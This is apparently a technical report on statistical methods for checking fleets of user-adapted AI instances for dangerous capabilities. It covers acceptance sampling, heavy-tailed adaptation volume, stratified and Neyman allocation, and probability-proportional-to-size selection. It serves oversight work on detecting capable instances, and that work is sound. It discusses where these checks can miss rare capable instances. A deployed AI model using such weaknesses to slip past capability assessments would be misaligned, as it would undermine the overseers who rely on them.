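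Pezzoli and Kim (2013), in *Monitoring health interventions*, describe an even smaller sample, taken during the last three days of a meningitis vaccination campaign in Niger. Each day the team chose the health area with the lowest reported coverage and sampled 16 people there. If too many were unvaccinated, the team recommended corrective action in that area while the campaign was still running.

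This is a useful precedent for AI assessors because the method helped officials decide where to act, even though people in a district are as varied as the memories stored for AI users and their vaccination status can change from one day to the next. But the samples were small because the teams were looking for large failures. Testing 16 instances would miss a capability present in 1% of the fleet 85% of the time. The Niger team also picked its areas because they looked bad, so an average of their results would not describe the whole country. An assessor could likewise check the most worrying product or user group first, but could not use the result as an estimate for the whole fleet.

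### Lots that keep changing

Unlike a box of bolts, an adapted instance may learn something new soon after inspection, so a pass applies only to the snapshots on the list. Factory standards also assume a common origin. Under MIL-STD-105, each lot should contain items of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions at essentially the same time, and ISO 2859-1 requires inspectors to treat each production process separately. Ten million instances may share a base model and memory software, but each user's history is in effect a separate production process.

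The calculation still holds for the fleet as a whole when instances have mixed origins, because the sample is drawn at random from a fixed list. But mixed origins limit what a pass means for any group within the fleet. Suppose 10,000 instances are above the threshold and all of them belong to a group of 20,000 security researchers. These instances make up 0.1% of the fleet, so the fleet passes the 299-test plan 74% of the time, even though half of the researchers have an instance with the capability.

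Smaller lots are a partial remedy. The provider could group instances by the version of the memory software they run, and perhaps by how long they have run it, and the assessor could test each group before the next update. Instances in the same lot would have more in common, and a failure would help identify the update responsible. However, each lot needs a full sample, so ten lots would take 2,990 tests under the zero-finding plan. If 0.1% of the instances in each lot would produce a finding, all ten lots would pass only 5% of the time, so even a provider with a good fleet would have at least one lot fail in almost every round. Plans that allow one or two findings are more workable when there are many lots.

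### When an average is the wrong limit

Passing inspection at a given AQL does not show that a lot meets it. ASTM, another standards body, defines the AQL as the "worst tolerable process average" over a continuing series of lots, which makes it a target for the producer's long-run output. For an AQL of 0.10%, the smallest sample in MIL-STD-105 is 125 items with no defects allowed. A fleet with 1% defective instances, ten times the limit, would pass that plan 28% of the time, and 125 clean tests support an upper bound of only 2.4% on the defect rate. A provider that advertised "inspected at an AQL of 0.1%" could easily mislead its customers.

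Tolerating an average defect rate makes sense for scratched casings or faulty switches, where a few more defects mean a few more repairs, but much less sense for a capability that could help one user kill many people. The lowest AQL in MIL-STD-105 is 0.01%, which would be 1,000 instances in the personal fleet, and the Department of Defense calls the standard's plans unsuitable for quality measured in defects per million. Dodge and Romig wrote in 1941 that sampling may not be appropriate where a characteristic is vital and inspecting every piece is feasible. By that reasoning, an assessor concerned about a catastrophic capability should test all 400 tenant adapters.

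Manufacturers often check for serious defects with sampling plans that allow none in the sample, and ISO publishes separate standards for these "accept-zero" systems. The zero applies only to the sample, so a fleet of ten million personal instances with 1,000 capable ones would still pass 299 tests 97% of the time. Accept-zero plans do suit severe capabilities in one respect, because a single confirmed case calls for action however small the share of capable instances. An assessor can reasonably use a plan with a published tolerance and operating characteristic curve for moderate harms, but not to rule out a catastrophic capability across ten million instances.

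## How unevenly are instances adapted, and does heavier use mean more capability?

A simple random sample is as likely to include an instance that has been opened twice as one that has been used every day for two years. If heavily used instances are above the threshold more often, an assessor could learn more by testing more of them. Whether this is worth doing depends on how unevenly *adaptation volume*, a measure of how much use has changed an instance, is spread across the fleet, and on whether instances with more of it score higher. OpenAI has published a fair amount about how use is spread, but it is much less clear whether heavier use means more capability.

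### How concentrated use is

The most detailed figures concern Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) added up how long each person's agents were active in a day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee using Codex had agents working for 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, which is possible because one person can run several agents at once. Customers outside OpenAI used Codex much less, and about two thirds never ran two agents at the same time in the week studied.

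OpenAI's staff have unlimited access and plenty of training, so they are not typical. But use is also very uneven among ordinary customers. Fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts used Codex over 28 days, yet Codex generated 16.5% of the group's output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT. The average Codex user must have generated at least 20 times as many tokens as the average person who didn't use it. Among business customers, 17.3% of users accounted for at least 63.3% of the tokens.

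Companies also differ in how heavily they use AI. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers each month by output tokens per active user and compares the top tenth with "typical" firms, those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. In June 2026 the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. The June ratio ranged from 5.3 in manufacturing to 11.7 in information and technology. Each week, 19% of active users at the top firms used skills, compared with 3% at typical firms.

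A tenant's shared adapter could learn from all the tokens its users generate, so the total matters more than the average per user. If a top firm had 50,000 users and a typical firm had 5,000, the top firm would generate 83 times as many tokens.

All these figures measure use rather than adaptation. An agent can work for 71 hours without adapting its instance if it saves no notes. Skill use is a somewhat closer measure. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of weekly Codex users invoked at least one skill in the week to 11 June, up from 5.4% at the start of March. However, that count includes preinstalled skills, such as image generation, which don't make one user's instance different from another's. Custom skills, such as a team's own guidelines for drawing charts, would be better evidence of adaptation.

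### Heavy tail or log-normal?

In a loose sense, a distribution has a heavy tail if a few units hold many times the typical value, and use clearly fits that description. For planning, it also matters how quickly the tail thins out. In a *log-normal* distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a normal curve. In a *power law*, the share of units at or above a value $x$ is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

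for values above some cutoff $x_{\min}$, and a smaller exponent $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. With $\alpha = 2.4$, about 38% of the units above any given value also exceed twice that value, however large it is. In a log-normal distribution, that percentage shrinks as the values grow.

A log-normal curve and a power law can agree over most of a fleet and differ greatly at the top. Assume that the 99th percentile of adaptation volume in the personal fleet is about 28 times the median, the same ratio as for the working hours of OpenAI's agents. The table shows both curves fitted to those two points and extended to the most adapted instances.

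| Instances above this volume, of 10 million | Log-normal, in multiples of the median | Power law, in multiples of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 28 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 210 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 540,000 |

An analyst needs the individual values to tell the curves apart. Song and Cai (2027), in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, follow a standard procedure from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman. They estimate the power law's cutoff and exponent, and discard any fit with fewer than 100 observations above the cutoff. They then use a bootstrap, generating many artificial datasets from the fitted curve and checking how often these fit it worse than the real data do. If that happens at least 10% of the time, the data are compatible with the curve. Finally, they use a likelihood ratio to compare how well the power law and a log-normal explain the same tail, because a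 power law can pass the bootstrap even when a log-normal also fits.

Song and Cai applied this test to how often an agent retrieves each of its own memories, so their results describe memories within one agent, not differences between users. When a language model chose the agent's actions, retrieval counts in three of four simulated environments were compatible with a truncated power law, which eventually falls off faster than a pure one. When actions were random, the counts looked more like a log-normal distribution. Yet the random agent's retrievals were slightly more concentrated, with the top tenth of memories receiving 47.7% of them, compared with 43.8% for the language model. A statement such as "the top 10% of users account for half of all use" is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the tail.

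The lengths of published skills show how a curve that fits most of the data can underestimate the largest values. *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) reports a median of 1,414 tokens and a 99th percentile of 9,253 across 40,285 skills. A log-normal distribution with those two values would typically put the longest skill at around 40,000 tokens, but the actual maximum was 116,239. One extreme file is weak evidence against a log-normal, and *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the sizes in a much larger collection as log-normal.

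The public figures for users are averages and percentiles, which cannot show how unevenly instances are adapted. A provider could easily find this out for its own fleet by analysing all 10 million adaptation volumes, because it can read them from logs without running capability tests.

### What memory and skills add

Even a complete record of volume would only help an assessor choose instances if volume were related to capability. Several 2026 experiments compared agents with and without accumulated experience, and many found gains.

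Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, and it can answer later questions with fewer queries if it remembers what the columns mean. The researchers ran each system once with its history and once with a fresh start for every problem. They then calculated the *normalised gain*,

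$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}},$$

which is the improvement as a share of the most that was possible. A system that averages 40 points out of 100 without history and 55 with it has a gain of 25%.

All twelve systems gained, by between 6.2% and 25.4%. The best one simply kept its whole history in the context window, and it gained very little in three of the six fields. A system that kept an elaborate playbook of lessons gained only 8.6%, at about twice the cost. These sequences contain a hidden structure for the agent to discover, so experience is more likely to help than it would be in a mixture of unrelated tasks. However, the models tested are no longer the newest. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Asawa said that Anthropic had since shown its Fable model outperforming Opus and Sonnet on the benchmark.

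Expert-written skills can help more. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, and these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the seven cybersecurity tasks it rose from 29.5% to 48.4%, and on one of them, intrusion detection, from zero to 81.5%. This is as close as these experiments come to a capability of concern, and it shows that a few files can take an agent from never passing a task to usually passing it.

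Agents that wrote their own skills did worse than agents with no skills, by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points in the three setups tested. Some never found the skills they had written, and others followed instructions that were wrong but stated with confidence. *FinSkillBench* (2026) reports a null result for investment tasks. Agents loaded their self-written skills in 97.7% of runs, excluding one model, but the skills rarely made them more accurate.

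Better methods of producing skills can change that result. In *Skill∞* (2026), agents on a version of the same benchmark passed 45.5% of the time without skills, 42.9% with skills they wrote unaided, 56.4% with expert-written skills, and 60.7% with skills that an automated process had repeatedly improved. A provider that introduced such a process could make many instances more capable at once, with no change in how much people used them.

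Skills can also transfer capability from one instance to another. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), a system turned a strong model's verified successes on tasks into skills for weaker models. On a set of banking tasks, these skills raised the weaker models' pass rates from 13.1–46.4% to 21.6–52.8%, compared with 57.2% for the strong model, Claude Opus 5.5. A new instance with such a skill installed may be much more capable from the first day, but a ranking by past use would place it near the bottom.

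Personal memory is harder to interpret because many tests of it measure recall. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about long conversation histories. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 17.6% correctly without the history and 90.0% when it could search the raw text. Across eleven dedicated memory systems, its scores ranged from 63% to 84%. Memory helps an instance recall what a user said, but these results don't show that it makes the instance better at difficult work.

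### When more experience lowers the score

Experiments that vary the amount of experience give mixed evidence on whether capability rises steadily with adaptation, so the most heavily used instances may not be the most capable. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) reports that two models operating apps on a screen improved by a total of 24.0% and 29.4% over five rounds. But in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) followed agents for longer and found that their scores rose and then fell. In one experiment, a coding agent could inspect, revise and delete its own memory while it solved a stream of visual puzzles. The table gives its accuracy with four models.

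| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The cause seems to be repeated rewriting. In another test, the researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it turn them into written lessons. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons in one pass, but only 52.6% of them by the tenth round when it revised the lessons after each puzzle. Both agents had learned from the same solutions, so measuring how much experience was behind their memories would not have revealed the difference in capability.

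Experience can also become outdated. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete tasks with a calendar, a task list or a mail program, then changed one detail of the program without announcing it. After the change, agents with one earlier task succeeded 46% of the time, those with three 33%, and those with ten 26%. Without a change, success rates stayed between 97% and 100%. The experienced agents copied what had worked before and seldom checked the documentation.

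*REM* (2026) suggests that memory may help mainly mid-range models. Across five coding models, memory helped the mid-range ones but made the strongest ones worse. This result is tentative because each model had only one run. By contrast, the expert-written skills in *SkillsBench* helped even the strongest models tested.

These losses are not very reassuring about safety, because a user whose instance has accumulated bad notes can often clear or disable its memory, which restores something close to the released model. Some losses are even easier to reverse. When Xu and colleagues told agents with one earlier task to check the result of each action, success rose from 46% to 91%, provided that the documentation was complete. An assessor who wants to know what an instance could do should therefore test it with and without its memory and count the higher score.

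### What real users' assistants answered

The experiments so far use histories that researchers designed. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) instead tested assistants that people were already using. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and returned the answers. For comparison, the researchers sent the same prompts to the same models many times through a developer interface, with no user history.

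Answers from users' accounts were more varied on all nine prompts that asked for recommendations. When asked to recommend companies, the model without a history named Tesla 93% of the time, while users' assistants named it 35% of the time. Two other prompts were multiple-choice questions about medicine. On one of them, users' assistants gave all four answers, including some that never appeared in the offline test.

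The study is good evidence that testing a model without user history can miss much of the variation in what people see, but it is much weaker evidence about capability. The researchers deliberately chose factual questions on which the model already gave inconsistent answers, and two questions are too few to measure the overall score of any user's instance. Consumer apps may also give a model instructions that the developer interface does not, so some of the difference could be unrelated to personal history.

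The researchers also simulated ten users and ran each on 514 multiple-choice questions. Scores differed between simulated users by roughly as much as the 3.7-percentage-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. For Gemini, some kinds of simulated history lowered every score below the offline range. The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old and were small for their time.

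Wang and colleagues do not report results by how long or how heavily each participant had used the assistant. If they had recorded this for all 800 people, their study could have been a first test of whether performance differs with heavier use.

### Which measures of volume are defensible

No single number describes how much an instance has adapted. The most defensible measures count what the instance has kept, because only that can affect its next answer.

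| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or agent hours | How much people have used the instance | Use may leave nothing behind |
| Size of stored memory | How much text later sessions can draw on | The text may be outdated or irrelevant to the capability |
| Number of memory updates | How often the system has rewritten its notes | Scores can fall as updates accumulate |
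| Saved skills, by source | Which procedures the instance can reuse | One good skill can matter more than many poor ones |
| Training examples behind an adapter | How much data has changed the weights | The data may have nothing to do with the capability |

Token counts are a reasonable stand-in if the provider records nothing better. OpenAI calls them an imperfect measure of business value but a useful proxy for how deeply people use AI. Its data don't support using them as a proxy for capability. An assessor should record several measures separately, along with the kind of work the instance does, because a combined score would hide the difference between an instance with a thousand notes about recipes and one with a thousand notes about software vulnerabilities.

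Usage volume can help testers choose which instances to test if it correlates with capability, even if heavier use doesn't make an instance more capable. For example, security researchers might be heavy users and also have unusually capable instances because of the work they do. Controlled experiments cannot reveal this kind of correlation because the experimenters decide how much experience each agent gets.

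The evidence is thinnest for adapters, since all the experiments described here change what a model reads and none trains an adapter for a particular user or tenant. Asawa and colleagues explicitly leave out methods that update weights. In the interview with Snorkel AI, Asawa predicted that such methods would eventually improve agents more than context management does, but said that even the failure modes of these methods were not yet fully known. The gains Microsoft reports from tuning don't show whether a tenant with twice as much data gets an adapter that is better at anything dangerous.

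None of the works cited here measures both adaptation volume and dangerous capability across real users' instances. An assessor could begin to study the relationship using the 299 tests already needed for a 1% bound, if each test produced a score and the provider supplied each tested instance's adaptation volume. The assessor would then have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.16 between the score and the logarithm of volume. But only about three of the 299 instances would come from the most adapted 1% of the fleet, so the assessor would learn little about the instances with the most memory, even from a clear correlation.

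## How should tests be divided among light users, heavy users and domains?

A simple random sample of 1,000 personal instances would contain only about ten from the most adapted 1% of the fleet. In *stratified sampling*, the assessor sorts the sampling frame into groups called *strata*, such as light, medium and heavy users, and draws a separate random sample from each. The assessor can then test 100 heavily used instances instead of ten.

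Testing extra heavy users would distort a plain average, so the estimate has to weight each stratum by its true size. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ of the fleet's $N$ instances, and the assessor tests $n_h$ of them and finds $x_h$ above the threshold, the estimated share is

$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\cdot\frac{x_h}{n_h}.$$

The variance of this estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_h^2}{n_h},$$

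where $S_h^2$ is the variance of the yes-or-no results within the stratum, which is almost exactly $p_h(1-p_h)$ if a share $p_h$ of its instances is above the threshold. A stratum therefore adds most to the error if it is large, has mixed results and gets few tests. A stratum in which the assessor tests every instance adds nothing, because the middle factor is then zero.

### Proportional and Neyman allocation

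Suppose light, medium and heavy users make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the personal fleet, and the assessor guesses that 0.05%, 1% and 20% of their instances are above the threshold. These numbers are only for illustration, because there is little evidence that heavier use means more capability. If the guesses are right, the overall share is 0.335%, or 33,500 instances, of which 20,000 belong to heavy users.

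*Proportional allocation* means testing the same fraction of every stratum. With 1,000 tests, this gives a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 0.17 percentage points, barely lower than the 0.18 points from a simple random sample.

Before the statistician Jerzy Neyman's work, survey practice emphasised giving every unit the same chance of selection, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), Neyman dropped that condition to get the most precision from a given number of units. Under *Neyman allocation*, the number of tests in each stratum is proportional to $N_h S_h$, the stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation.

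| Stratum | Instances | Guessed share above the threshold | Tests, proportional | Tests, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 9,000,000 | 0.05% | 900 | 608 |
| Medium | 900,000 | 1% | 90 | 271 |
| Heavy | 100,000 | 20% | 10 | 121 |
| Standard error | | | 0.17 points | 0.10 points |

Proportional allocation would need about 2,700 tests to match the precision of 1,000 tests under Neyman allocation. The Neyman sample would also give the assessor about 27 instances above the threshold to study, instead of three.

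Suppose the assessor finds no instances above the threshold among the light users, three among the medium users and 24 among the heavy users. That is 2.7% of the tested instances, but the weighted estimate for the fleet is 0.30%. Each light user's instance in the sample represents about 14,800 others, so finding one above the threshold among them would raise the fleet estimate to 0.45%.

Some instances may cost more to test than others. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim's *TS-Neyman* (2026) gives a version of Neyman's formula for unequal costs, in which $n_h$ is proportional to $N_h S_h/\sqrt{c_h}$ and $c_h$ is the cost of one test. Suppose a heavy user's instance costs four times as much to test because each task involves searching a much longer memory, and the budget would pay for 1,000 tests of light users. The formula then gives 543, 241 and 54 tests, with a standard error of 0.117 points. Neyman's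 original proportions, which ignore cost, would give 0.122 points, so an assessor who knows the costs only roughly loses little precision.

### Choosing the strata

The provider must be able to use its records to assign every instance to a stratum before any full test. Sorting mistakes reduce the gain in precision but don't bias the estimate, because each instance still belongs to exactly one stratum of known size.

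That gain depends on how different the strata are. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's benchmark score from a small sample of the questions. It divides the questions into five strata by how much a weaker model's answers vary between attempts. This reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with a simple random sample. The reduction in the invented fleet is 67%, but only because heavy users' instances are assumed to be 400 times as likely as light users' to be above the threshold.

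The assessor should divide instances by usage intensity, preferably measured by stored memory or saved skills, and make the top stratum narrow because adaptation volume is very unevenly spread. A division at the median would group the 100,000 most adapted instances with 4.9 million others, and few of them would be sampled.

Dividing tests by domain may matter more than dividing them by usage. In the earlier example, the fleet usually passed inspection even though half of its 20,000 security researchers had a capable instance. If those researchers had their own stratum, five tests there would find at least one capable instance 97% of the time. For a biological capability, the assessor would want a separate stratum for people who do laboratory or life-science work.

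Tenants should have strata based on staff numbers as well as domain, because a large company's adapter serves many more people.

Combining all these criteria quickly increases the number of strata. Three levels of use and 20 domains make 60 strata, with about 17 of the 1,000 tests in each. Dividing them again by four versions of the memory software leaves about four tests per stratum, and four clean tests are compatible with a share as high as 53%. The assessor also needs at least two tests in a stratum to estimate its variance. It is usually better to divide finely only where there is a specific reason for concern. For example, the assessor could create separate strata for biology and security work among medium and heavy users and leave everyone else in three broad usage groups, which makes seven strata.

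Neyman allocation minimises only the error of the overall figure, so it is no longer the right target if the assessor also has to report on each domain. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* identifies the same conflict in surveys that have to describe both small groups and the whole population. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* describes a compromise between Neyman allocation and other allocations, and reports that France's statistics office, INSEE, has applied the method.

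### When the guesses are wrong

Neyman allocation is optimal only if the guessed shares are right. If usage were unrelated to capability and every stratum had a share of 0.335%, the 608, 271 and 121 tests would give a standard error of 0.21 percentage points. A simple random sample of 734 would be about as precise, so the wrong guess would waste roughly a quarter of the tests.

A much worse mistake is to test very few instances in a large stratum that seems safe. For example, an assessor might allot 600 tests to heavy users, 300 to medium users and only 100 to light users. If 0.5% of light users' instances are above the threshold, the true overall share is 0.74%, but the 100 tests would miss all of them 61% of the time. In that case, the assessor would typically report an overall share of 0.29% with a standard error of 0.05 points. The result would look very precise because a stratum without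 findings appears to have no variance.

Replacing the guesses with results from a small pilot can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the assessor divides a pilot of 100 tests almost equally among the three strata. About 71% of the time, the pilot would produce no findings among light or medium users. The estimated standard deviations for both groups would then be zero, and Neyman's formula would allocate all 900 remaining tests to heavy users.

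Cai and Rafi, in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022), found that an allocation based on a small pilot can do worse than an even split, however large the main study is. They warn about several situations, including outcomes with high kurtosis, where rare extreme values account for much of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while a result that is positive 0.05% of the time has a kurtosis of about 2,000.

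Morikawa and colleagues compared ways of allocating tests in a simulated evaluation with five strata, where a model's error rate ranged from 2% to 35%. They measured each method's squared error against that of an ideal allocation based on the true variances. Equal numbers of tests in every stratum produced at most 1.5 times the ideal error. A two-stage method that relied on a small pilot produced up to 38 times the ideal error, and a method that updated its estimates after every test but always chose the stratum where another test looked most useful produced up to 79 times. Their own method draws a plausible variance for each stratum at random, then tests the stratum where those values imply the largest improvement. Strata with few tests have very uncertain variances, so the method keeps testing them, and its error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. However, it chooses one test at a time,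 which makes it poorly suited to slow capability evaluations. The lowest error rate in the simulation was also 40 times the guessed share for light users.

Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, proposes a cautious rule for experiments with a single pilot. The researcher calculates a confidence interval for each standard deviation and, in the simplest case, puts the midpoint into Neyman's formula instead of the estimate itself. After a pilot of 100 tests in the invented fleet, the intervals for light and medium users would still be very wide, and this calculation would leave nearly nine tenths of the remaining tests with light users. This is safe, but the assessor has learned very little from the pilot. Yamin suggests a pilot of about $n^{2/3}$ out of $n$ tests, which is 100 out of 1,000. For a rare capability, a pilot of that size is more useful for finding faults in the test procedure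 and checking the guess about heavy users than for estimating shares far below 1%.

The assessor can also guard against wrong guesses about the standard deviations without running a pilot. Liu and colleagues add a constant to every guessed standard deviation so that no stratum gets almost no tests. Adding 0.05 in the invented fleet changes the allocation to 784, 162 and 54. If the guesses are right, the standard error rises only from 0.10 to 0.11 points. If usage is irrelevant, the variance is 9% higher than under simple random sampling, compared with 36% for the pure Neyman allocation. Adding a constant is therefore probably the best default for a first assessment.

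A minimum number of tests per stratum serves a similar purpose. Morikawa and colleagues recommend a minimum because optimising a single average can neglect groups that matter for safety or policy. The assessor can set it by deciding how large a share would be unacceptable to miss. Ruling out a share of 5% in a stratum takes 59 clean tests, and ruling out 10% takes 29.

If a stratum is small and extreme, the assessor can test all of it instead of guessing. With 100 tests for 400 tenant adapters, the assessor could test the 40 largest tenants and a random 60 of the other 360. If all the tests are clean, as many as 16 of the smaller tenants' adapters could still be above the threshold. A simple random sample of 100 would have reduced that maximum to 10 adapters, but those could include the largest ones. If no tenant outside the top 40 has more than 5,000 staff, the 16 adapters serve at most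 80,000 people, whereas 10 adapters at the largest tenants could serve 500,000. Testing all of the largest tenants gives a weaker bound on the number of adapters above the threshold but a much stronger one on the number of people with access to them.

### An upper bound for the whole fleet

Survey statisticians often calculate an upper bound by adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. This bound can be too low when a stratum has no findings, because the calculation treats that stratum's share as known to be exactly zero. With no findings among light users, three among medium users and 24 among heavy users, it would give 0.41% for the whole fleet. But 608 clean tests of light users are compatible with a share of up to 0.49% among them, and the affected light-user instances alone would then make up 0.44% of the fleet. *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and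 Stark, 2024) shows that a standard stratified test can also exceed its nominal 5% error rate when the values within strata are very skewed.

A simple and valid alternative is to calculate a bound for each stratum and add the bounds, weighted by stratum size. For all three bounds to hold together 95% of the time, each needs a confidence level of 98.3%. If all 1,000 tests in the Neyman allocation were clean, the sum would be 0.77%. This is needlessly high because it assumes that every stratum is at its limit at once. If that were true, a clean sample would occur only about once in 200,000 assessments.

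Better methods test the total directly. Suppose 0.5% of the fleet, or 50,000 instances, is above the threshold. The assessor calculates the chance of a clean sample for every way of dividing these instances among the strata. The chance is highest, at 3.4%, if they all belong to light users, because that stratum has the fewest tests for its size. Since 3.4% is below 5%, the assessor can rule out a total of 0.5% without knowing the true distribution. The largest total that this method cannot rule out is 0.44%.

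If a simple random or proportional sample of 1,000 had found no capable instances, the upper bound on their share would have been 0.30%. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate when capable instances are concentrated where the assessor expects them, but an upper bound must also hold if they are elsewhere. An assessor who expects to find none in any stratum should therefore stay close to proportional allocation.

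*Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* compares three methods on two strata of 200 and 100 units, with 75 tests and no findings. Adding separate bounds for the two strata gives an upper bound of 23 units. Wendell and Schmee's method, which searches through all distributions as above, gives 10, the same as a simple random sample of 75. This method becomes impractical with more strata, and one calculation with four strata was still running after a week. A faster method calculates how probable the result in each stratum would be, then combines these probabilities. It gives 16 in the small example, but it can handle 100 strata, where its bound is 1,384 units, compared with 3,198 from adding separate bounds.

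The fast method is less helpful for the sample with 27 findings. Adding bounds gives 1.2%, and combining probabilities gives about 1.1%. An approximation from cancer statistics does better. Age-adjusted death rates are also sums of weighted counts, many of them zero. Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*, in effect add one imaginary finding where a finding has the most weight, then base the upper limit on a gamma distribution. Their method gives 0.75% for the invented fleet, or 0.44% if there are no findings. It has no general proof, but *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals for age-adjusted mortality* reports that it is the only such method that stayed within its stated error rate in every setting examined, though its intervals were often wider than necessary.

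Election auditors have developed methods for stratified samples that remain valid even if they check the results after every ballot. Spertus and colleagues keep a running score for each stratum, which rises as the results contradict a hypothetical share. With three strata, adding separate bounds requires each score to reach 59. Their method instead multiplies the scores and requires a product of only 20, which three scores of about 2.7 would achieve. The product must reach 20 for every way of dividing the hypothetical total among the strata. An assessor who tests in batches could use the same approach to stop early.

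Separate bounds still have one advantage, because the assessor can publish all of them together. After a completely clean Neyman sample, they would show that at most 3.3% of heavy users' instances are above the threshold, which a single figure for the fleet would not. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that give guarantees for each stratum from more efficient methods that cover only the overall average. The assessor should decide which bounds to report before drawing the sample, because picking the most favourable one afterwards would raise the error rate above 5%.

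## Should an instance's chance of selection grow with its adaptation volume?

Within a stratum, every instance has the same chance of selection, even if the most adapted one has a hundred times the volume of the least adapted. Under *sampling with probability proportional to size*, a single draw instead picks instance $i$ with probability $p_i = v_i/V$, where $v_i$ is the instance's adaptation volume and $V$ is the fleet's total. *Adaptive Threshold Sampling* (2017) gives the example of estimating a state's corn production, where it helps to favour large farms.

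An assessor who wants to bound the share of use should select each instance with a probability in proportion to its adaptation volume. The case for this is weaker if the goal is to bound the share of instances, and it is then usually safer to let the probability rise more slowly than volume.

### Correcting for unequal chances

Take four tenants with volumes of 50, 30, 15 and 5 billion tokens, and suppose only the 30-billion tenant has an adapter above the threshold. If the assessor returns each tenant to the list after drawing it, every draw has a 30% chance of picking that one. The *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator*, from 1943, divides each result by its draw probability and averages over the $n$ draws:

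$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{y_j}{p_j},$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for a finding and 0 otherwise, and $\hat Y$ estimates the number of instances above the threshold. If two draws produce the 30-billion and 50-billion tenants, the estimate is $(1/0.3 + 0/0.5)/2$, or 1.67. Drawing the capable tenant twice gives 3.33 and missing it twice gives 0. Over all possible draws the average is exactly 1, the true number.

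The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, from 1952, suits samples that contain each instance at most once. It uses the inclusion probability $\pi_i$:

$$\hat Y = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

When two of the four tenants are sampled in proportion to volume, the inclusion probabilities are 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The estimate is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, in the 60% of samples that contain the capable tenant and 0 in the rest, so it again averages 1. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, explain the weight $1/\pi_i$ as the number of population units that the sampled unit represents.

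### When it beats equal chances

The table compares the standard errors, in percentage points, of three rules for 1,000 tests of the personal fleet. It reuses the earlier guesses that 0.05% of light users' instances, 1% of medium users' and 20% of heavy users' are above the threshold. It also assumes that medium users have 10 times, and heavy users 100 times, the volume of light users.

| Chance of selection | Share of instances, if the guesses are right | Share of instances, if volume is irrelevant | Share of use, if the guesses are right |
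|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 0.18 | 0.18 | 5.1 |
| Proportional to the square root of volume | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Proportional to volume | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.8 |

The true share of use in this example is 7.5%, so an equal-chance sample would reveal almost nothing about it. Proportional selection estimates it well because every finding adds the same amount, one thousandth of all use. But when proportional selection is used to estimate the share of instances, a finding in a light user's instance adds 100 times as much as one in a heavy user's, and those few large weights make the estimate unstable. Selecting in proportion to the square root of volume works better for this estimate, for the same reason that Neyman allocation uses standard deviations. If the likelihood of being above the threshold rises in proportion to volume, the standard deviation of a rare yes-or-no result rises roughly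 with the square root of volume. The square-root rule also does little harm if volume turns out not to matter, so it seems the better default for counting instances.

Auditors use proportional selection widely and have some evidence that it fits their problem. The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017) recommends it where recorded values vary greatly and larger items tend to contain larger errors. The US National Research Council's *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes a study of 55 sets of customer debts, which an accounting firm had picked because they contained many errors. The median error rate was 2.4% per item but 4.0% per dollar, because larger items were more often wrong. Assessors of AI fleets have no comparable evidence.

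### One small instance with an enormous weight

In the invented personal fleet, a given light user's instance has a 1 in 28,000 chance of being included in 1,000 picks, so a finding there counts as 28,000 instances. An instance used a hundredth as much would count as 2.8 million if it entered the sample and scored above the threshold. The assessor would then report, based on that one test, that 28% of the fleet has the capability.

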